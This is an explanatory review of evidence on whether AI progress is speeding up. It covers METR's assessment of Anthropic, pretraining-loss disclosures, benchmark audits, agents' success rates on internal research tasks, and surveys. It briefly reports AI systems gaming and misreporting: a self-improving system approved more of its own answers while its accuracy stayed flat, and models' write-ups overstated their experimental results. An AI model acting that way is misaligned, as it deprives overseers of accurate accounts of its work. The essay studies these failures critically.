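That may have exaggerated the break in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale predicts time horizons fairly well, and their formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 about 46 minutes. On those figures, the leading models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. The easy stretch can't explain why horizons kept doubling so quickly in 2025, when the best models were already past it.

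A post called *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes the faster trend to a one-time effect. Companies at first used very little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so they could increase it extremely fast. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, its compute can grow only as fast as the company's total. If so, the trend would return to its old slope, and the speedup would have brought progress forward by less than a year in total.

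The pace had not fallen back by the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, over three times that of Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. METR added that this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The time horizon is thus becoming less useful for judging whether the pace has changed again.

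### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about one company's pace comes from a small METR team that examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team saw test results for released and unreleased models, records of compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

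The main public measurement is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

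Readers can't check much beyond that. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. It also warned that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

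Anthropic's public estimate had been slightly lower. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was slightly under two and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible.

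The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The insiders and outsiders disagreed about how to describe nearly the same number.

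METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works out what that estimate would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the hidden evidence.

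Suppose half of the growth in models' abilities comes from more training compute and half from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for abilities to grow twice as fast. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work researchers do, so tripling it takes nine times as much work. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Because the easier discoveries are made first, she thinks the multiple needed by now may be about ten.

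Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, and Cotra notes that this closely matches her figure. The match is weak evidence, because her figure could be much higher or lower under other reasonable assumptions and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, which is the point in dispute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test them, and some of the credit belongs to that compute. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs double, progress doubles and labour accounts for 55% of the increase. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a share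 of 44%. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for compute that would have been useless without it.

According to nostalgebraist, AI assistance may not be needed to explain Anthropic's faster progress. Anthropic's trend steepened about twofold in late 2025, on both the public ECI and the AECI. OpenAI's trend steepened by a similar amount in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped. Yet the industry as a whole has not sped up fourfold. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later and then taken the lead, as OpenAI did before it. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies' models are included fits this explanation well. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation requires a delay of many months between Anthropic's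 first reasoning models and its large-scale training of them.

A single exceptional family of models could also account for part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points fit both a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest models, and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected the explanation of a jump with no change in slope.

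Anthropic said that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible, though the company kept the details secret. That spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Both judgements are compatible with METR's view that AI's contribution became dominant only later.

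### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, a kind of figure that companies normally keep secret (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He wants developers to use this measure when they agree on common safety standards.

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next in text it had not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

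Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, hence the sevenfold acceleration. A table in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, shows that this is a different event from the break of 2024.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
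| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose by 22 points while loss stayed almost the same. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was much less capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

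The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss trend bent sharply but the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Loss doesn't measure this gain, which heavily affects scores on hard tasks. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual research.

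In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) thinks the bend appeared because researchers had made ordinary progress all along and OpenAI released it all at once, together with the gains from a large stock of unused compute. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

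The figures are at least consistent with that. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. That is only about twice the slow rate in Cotra and Denain's fit, so much of the sevenfold ratio comes from how little loss fell during the stall. A doubling would still be notable, because each further cut in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

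The measurement may be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but mentions another concern, that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces and may not have corrected for this. That change came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a bend in 2026. The test text also comes entirely from OpenAI's own code, so better training data for programming would lower the loss even if the model improved at nothing else.

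Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. A developer can shift the numbers by changing its training mix or the format of the test.

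Anthropic's published loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher ability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If so, better methods and data probably contributed more to the gains than size did.

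### Data that could settle the disputes

Some of the explanations imply different results over the next year. If Anthropic's acceleration came from starting large-scale reasoning training late, its AECI should keep rising at the new, faster rate and eventually slow. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, AECI growth should keep speeding up, unless discoveries get harder at the same rate. Anthropic could settle much of the argument now by publishing how much compute it spent on reinforcement learning each quarter since 2024. A sharp rise just before October 2025 would favour nostalgebraist's explanation. Monthly figures for the compute it uses in experiments would test Tadepalli's claim.

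Davidson uses invented numbers to describe an experiment that would separate the effect of better pretraining methods from that of larger training runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ calculations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that advantage may appear only in larger runs, so the company should also train a model with the new methods but only 10²⁵ calculations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed scale.

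Repeating the experiment with OpenAI's methods from every few months since 2023 would show whether gw is right. Delayed gains would appear as a steady rise in efficiency through 2024 and 2025, even though the released models did not improve. A real acceleration would appear as a much faster rise in 2026. This measure also avoids most of the objection about units, because needing half as much compute means the same thing at any point on the scale. Measuring loss on several larger collections of text, including some that isn't code, would address Ord's worry. Davidson has asked the companies to publish the fixed-scale comparisons.

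## How much of the progress on tests carries over to real work?

Nearly all the evidence that progress has sped up comes from tests. Researchers who rechecked old scores found that newer systems really were better in some fields, but that in at least one field most of the reported progress wasn't real. In real research work inside AI companies, models manage much shorter tasks than benchmark results suggest, although they are improving quickly there too.

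The modern benchmark is partly a product of the AI winters. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) recount that DARPA, after years of broken promises, needed a way to tell whether the researchers it funded were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same problem with the same public data, then tests their programs on withheld data. This makes it harder to impress a sponsor with specially chosen examples like those in the 1954 translation demonstration, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between an old method and a new one.

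### The metric learning audit

Metric learning trains a network to measure how similar two things are. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Training moves photographs of the same bird species closer together and pushes different species apart. To find more pictures of a bird, a program finds the photographs with the nearest positions.

A classic method from 2006, contrastive loss, gives the network a penalty to reduce. If two photographs of the same species are a distance *p* apart, and two of different species are *q* apart, the penalty is

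loss = max(0, *p* − *a*) + max(0, *b* − *q*)

Here *a* is the distance allowed within a species and *b* is the distance required between species. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1, a matching pair at distance 0.5 adds 0.3, and a mismatched pair at distance 0.6 adds 0.4. Researchers later proposed many replacements for this formula and often reported more than twice the accuracy of the 2006 method.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, reran old and new metric learning methods under equal conditions, and most of the reported improvement disappeared. They also explained why the newer methods had seemed so much better.

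The old methods' low scores seem to have started with a 2016 paper that tested poor versions of them. For one method, it used only half as many pairs as there were images in each training batch. A batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs, but this version would learn from only 16. The paper also tested the triplet loss, another classic method, with one setting about ten times too high. Most later papers copied the resulting low scores instead of running the old methods properly.

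The new methods also had advantages unrelated to their formulas. Researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Before any metric learning, GoogLeNet matched birds correctly 41% of the time, and the newer ResNet50 did so 49% of the time. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 but compared its results with other researchers' GoogLeNet results. In 2019 another team gained two points by freezing part of its network during training, which it mentioned in its code but not in its paper.

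Most teams at the time measured accuracy on the test set throughout training and reported the best figure. Suppose a method's true accuracy is 65% and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 5 measurements will be about 66.2%, and the best of 100 will be about 67.5%. Reported accuracy would therefore rise as cheaper computing allowed more measurements, even if the methods did not improve. Most papers gave no margin of error that might have warned readers.

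In their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same starting network and image processing. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, chose the best without looking at the test set, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table shows how often the nearest photograph was of the right kind.

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
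| Starting network only | – | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Contrastive loss, the 2006 method, beat all the newer methods on birds. The newer methods did better on cars and products. On cars, CosFace made about a fifth fewer errors than contrastive loss, which is a useful gain but far less than a doubling.

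Image search did improve in those years, because the starting networks got better. The designers of new formulas were partly taking credit for other people's work. Most of the new methods were about equally good, so anyone who judged the pace of progress by counting them would have overestimated it.

Musgrave and colleagues list similar critiques of research on recommender systems, information retrieval and the pruning of neural networks, so the problem affects several areas of machine learning. Nobody knows how common it is, because people tend to audit areas that already look suspicious.

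### The ImageNet retest

ImageNet was an obvious place to look for the same problem, since researchers had been tuning their models on the same test images for almost a decade. To find out whether the models had merely adapted to those images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same period as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

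| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new images. By a more lenient measure, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its first five guesses, the best model's drop in accuracy equaled about five years of progress.

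However, the order of the models hardly changed. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. The later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the earlier ones did, though they should have lost the most if their scores had come from years of tuning on the old images. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10.

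"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that the images in its new test set were slightly harder than the originals. On a test set built from only the easiest candidates, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. A claim of "human-level" accuracy can therefore depend on small decisions about which photographs to keep, but the improvement from one model to the next depended much less on those decisions.

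The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Recht and colleagues compared complete systems on identical images and found that the newer ones were better. Musgrave and colleagues asked whether one ingredient was responsible for an improvement. The ImageNet retest can't show this, because nobody retrained AlexNet with everything researchers had learned since 2012.

### Validity, contamination and small samples

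According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score is enough to predict how a model will do on similar data if the test data are independent of the model, form a random sample of the problem and are numerous enough. Concluding that image recognition in general is improving also requires evidence that the gains extend to other collections of images, and that the test captures what people mean by recognising an image. They think ImageNet can support this broader conclusion if researchers check these assumptions.

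Language models may not meet the first condition, because they learn from so much text that they may already have seen the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. A company can also train a model on tasks very like those in a test without copying any of them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that part of METR's original time-horizon chart was based on only 14 tasks, and that descriptions of the collection they came from were public. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and a company could hire contractors to write more of them. This training might really make a model better at cybersecurity puzzles, but the chart would exaggerate its progress on other kinds of work.

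METR's collection has grown since then, but it still has few very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66 hours). METR often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person.

Leaderboards, the public rankings attached to most benchmarks, create the same temptation as the test sets in metric learning, because teams can keep submitting until they get a lucky score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that studies of ImageNet and of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, found that repeated submission distorts scores less than worst-case theory predicts.

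Chen and colleagues examined a newer field, in which researchers build AI systems that revise their own instructions, tools or training. Of 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the result on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes. Only 22% reran the whole process at least twice and checked the results, so most could not rule out a lucky run. Of 26 studies that claimed a better procedure for making improvements, only 4 compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget.

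A system can get better at passing its own checks without getting better at the task. In one experiment, a model approved more and more of its own answers while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the job it was learning.

### From test tasks to research tasks

METR designed time horizons partly because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Hours are easier to grasp than percentages, but they have also misled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects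 horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* suggests that this is probably the main reason people still do so many tasks that take an hour or even ten minutes.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's staff presumably have high standards for work in their own speciality, but models would need to meet such standards before AI companies could leave research to them.

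OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often agents succeed at work the company's researchers give them. Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. Another AI system classified the agents' attempts as successes or failures and estimated how long each task would take a person. Agents were succeeding more often than in January, but over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

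OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without such help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may partly reflect better delegation.

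### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He converts a model's score on the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks, into the task length at which METR's trend implies 80% success. He then divides this by the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on a company's own work.

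For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they don't compare one company's agents with another company's better model.

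OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Two success rates are enough to draw a curve of success against task length, assuming that the curve is S-shaped like METR's and that the middle of each range of task lengths can represent the whole range.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
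| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his number for OpenAI is plausible. But both months' 80% horizons lie far outside the two ranges, and a slightly different curve would change those horizons a lot.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the charts predict. The table supports this at 80% success, where the horizon grew by only about a quarter to a third in seven months. At 50% success it more than doubled, a rate of one doubling about every five months. That is faster than METR's original estimate of seven months for its test tasks, but slower than the roughly three and a half months it later found for recent models. The growth rates at the two thresholds differ because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Whether progress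 on real work looks slow therefore depends heavily on how reliable the agents need to be.

The size of the gap also depends on the success threshold. On OpenAI's October curve, the 50% horizon is eight times the 80% horizon. On a benchmark where the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon. Compared with such a benchmark, a 33-fold gap at 80% success would shrink to about 16-fold at 50%.

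One objection Naam addresses is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for something that nobody could do, while METR tries to give models tasks that people can complete. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time. Leaving those tasks out would raise the 80% horizon in October from 16 to about 33 minutes, which would halve the gap but still leave a large one.

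The ECI may also be a poor basis for the comparison. Converting one benchmark score into another adds error, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in Naam's favour would reduce the 33 to 14.

METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI would count the same task as shorter, which would account for part of the ratio.

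Anthropic may also be well ahead of the companies that Naam studied. He used little of its data because it has not published comparable success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad request under human supervision, so one can't convert this figure into a horizon. Claude also supplied some of the ratings used in the measure.

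Together, these objections could shrink Naam's gap several-fold, but they don't eliminate it. He is still right that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks is a bad guide to how long an agent can work unaided on whatever a researcher needs.

### How useful is an agent that often fails?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus calls 50% success a low bar and notes the lack of data for 95% or 99% success. An agent that fails half the time is no substitute for an employee who works alone.

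An agent that often fails can still save time if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average time falls to just under two hours. If checking takes an hour and 40 minutes, using the agent takes longer on average than doing the task without it.

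OpenAI's researchers evidently value agents. The Rundown AI reports a survey of 101 people there, in which the typical respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", or careless machine-made work.

More output takes more work to check. The day after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

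### Inventing a method and rewriting a program

Epoch AI tested a much harder part of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

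Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem, even though they had already been exposed to the human method. That exposure makes their results harder to interpret. This sort of test quickly becomes less useful, because once people publish a method, it enters the training data for the next models.

The experiment covered only one invention, so it can't show how often models would succeed at others. Results inside the companies may also be changing. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

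Agents have meanwhile finished software projects that would normally take months or years. Jarred Sumner describes one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. With one engineer supervising, Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days.

GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

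Agents can rewrite a huge program even though they fail at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, partly because the old program is an unusually complete description of what the new one should do. An agent can run both versions, compare them and fix the differences, thousands of times if necessary. Nobody can check a new training method against an existing answer like this. The engineers also stepped in when they needed to, and people are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned.

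These projects show that progress on programming tests has carried over to some very large pieces of real work. They are weaker evidence about work where most of the difficulty is figuring out what to do.

### Adoption and profits

Effects on the wider economy have been slower to appear. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses, and over 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

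One possible explanation is that the technology isn't good enough. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) asked in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* why every business wasn't using machine learning if it had effectively solved ImageNet. They answered that models usually work much worse when conditions differ from those in training, cost a lot to keep up to date and are hard to trust. Naam's data suggest that some of this is still true.

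But the same figures could appear even if the technology were improving very fast. McKinsey's 37% is a share of companies, and it would stay the same if each of them went from saving 1% of its costs to saving 10%. Profits can also stay flat while the technology improves, because competing companies that all cut their costs may have to pass the savings on to customers.

The parts of a job that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up the whole job. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

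| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold |
| 40% | 1.7-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold |

Raising the share of a job that a model can do from 20% to 40% makes little difference, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the speed. Steady technical progress could therefore have modest economic effects for years and then large ones. Companies also have to reorganise their work before they see much benefit, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect the pace to depend more on such changes than on the models' abilities. Speech recognition took about twenty years to reach ordinary buyers. Spending can also make progress look greater than it is, as it did during the expert-systems boom.

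AI companies' own research shows the limits of the technology better, because slow adoption is not much of an obstacle there. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of activity per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. Because researchers used the agents so heavily, the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours probably reflects the agents' abilities and how clearly people described the tasks more than any reluctance to use them.

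## What do surveys say insiders and outsiders think of the pace?

Most AI researchers surveyed think progress in their own area has sped up, and the American public doesn't seem to doubt it. American adults rate today's AI about as highly as the staff of one leading AI company do, but they expect less from AI over the next few years and are much less confident that it will do them any good. People can believe that AI is improving fast and wish it weren't, so doubts about its benefits are not necessarily doubts about its progress.

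### Past progress

The research group AI Impacts has been surveying AI researchers with various collaborators since 2016. In the first round, 67% said that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% said the first half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the round of autumn 2023, in which 2,778 researchers took part. This time the question was about the area of AI in which each person had worked longest, and most again said that progress had been faster in the second half.

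These careers were short, with a median of six years in 2016. In 2023 the median time in the area was five years. Someone who had worked in an area for five years by autumn 2023 was comparing the two and a half years before spring 2021 with the two and a half years after it, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Few respondents can have worked through a winter, so we can't use their answers to judge whether progress is faster now than it was then.

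The question also doesn't define "faster". If scores grow by the same percentage every year, the later gains are larger in points, so a researcher could correctly say the second half was faster even though the growth rate never changed. People also tend to move into areas where progress is speeding up, and those whose areas stalled are less likely to be publishing at the leading conferences where AI Impacts found most of the people it contacted.

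Robin Hanson, an economist who had once worked in AI, got a very different answer around 2012. He informally asked a small number of AI specialists how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10% of the way, and most of them had noticed no acceleration. At those rates, reaching human ability would take another 180 to 380 years.

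Hanson's sample was tiny and not random, but his question covered a much longer period, including most of the slump after the expert-systems bust. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because his specialists were looking back over the years just before neural networks became dominant. They were also measuring progress against the whole distance to human ability, and a field can improve much faster than before while covering only a small part of that distance.

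The closest equivalent question for the public is whether AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said yes, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). Those who said yes presumably think AI is developing fast, but the answer is mostly a complaint and can't show whether people think the pace has changed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

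### Present abilities

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). One set of questions covered eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents said when they thought AI could do each task as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether anyone would actually use it for that. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do now.

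*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, describes the 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff who took part. The polling company Morning Consult collected the adults' answers and weighted them to match the population by age, education, income and other characteristics. The adults had all signed up to answer online surveys, so the sample leaves out people who don't use the internet and may make the public look more familiar with AI than it is. The staff came from every department of Anthropic, and some presumably work in law, sales or recruitment and are insiders only in a loose sense.

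An earlier Anthropic poll also suggests that the public thinks highly of today's AI. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans recruited through the polling company YouGov. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and independent thinking* reports that about three quarters rated AI at least as good as people at research, though most did not want it in their own work. Many respondents may have taken "research" to mean looking things up, which is much easier than making a discovery.

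Academic researchers may think that the public and the companies are both too impressed with AI. In March 2025, AAAI, the society whose 1984 panel discussed a possible AI winter, published a survey of researchers as part of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched the reality.

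That question does not specify whose perception is wrong, or in which direction. The direction is clearer from the next question, which was how the mismatch was hindering AI research. 74% answered that hype was driving the direction of research. But the wording assumes that the mismatch does harm, which encourages people to report some. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 36%, or about 170 people, chose this one. Researchers annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose it.

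The AAAI report also came out about eight months before Anthropic's earlier poll and well over a year before the August 2026 poll, and models improved a great deal in that time. Even if most academics were right in 2025 that people overrated AI, those people's opinions might be accurate now.

### Expectations for 2030

Anthropic's staff and the public disagreed much more about the future than about the present.

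| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
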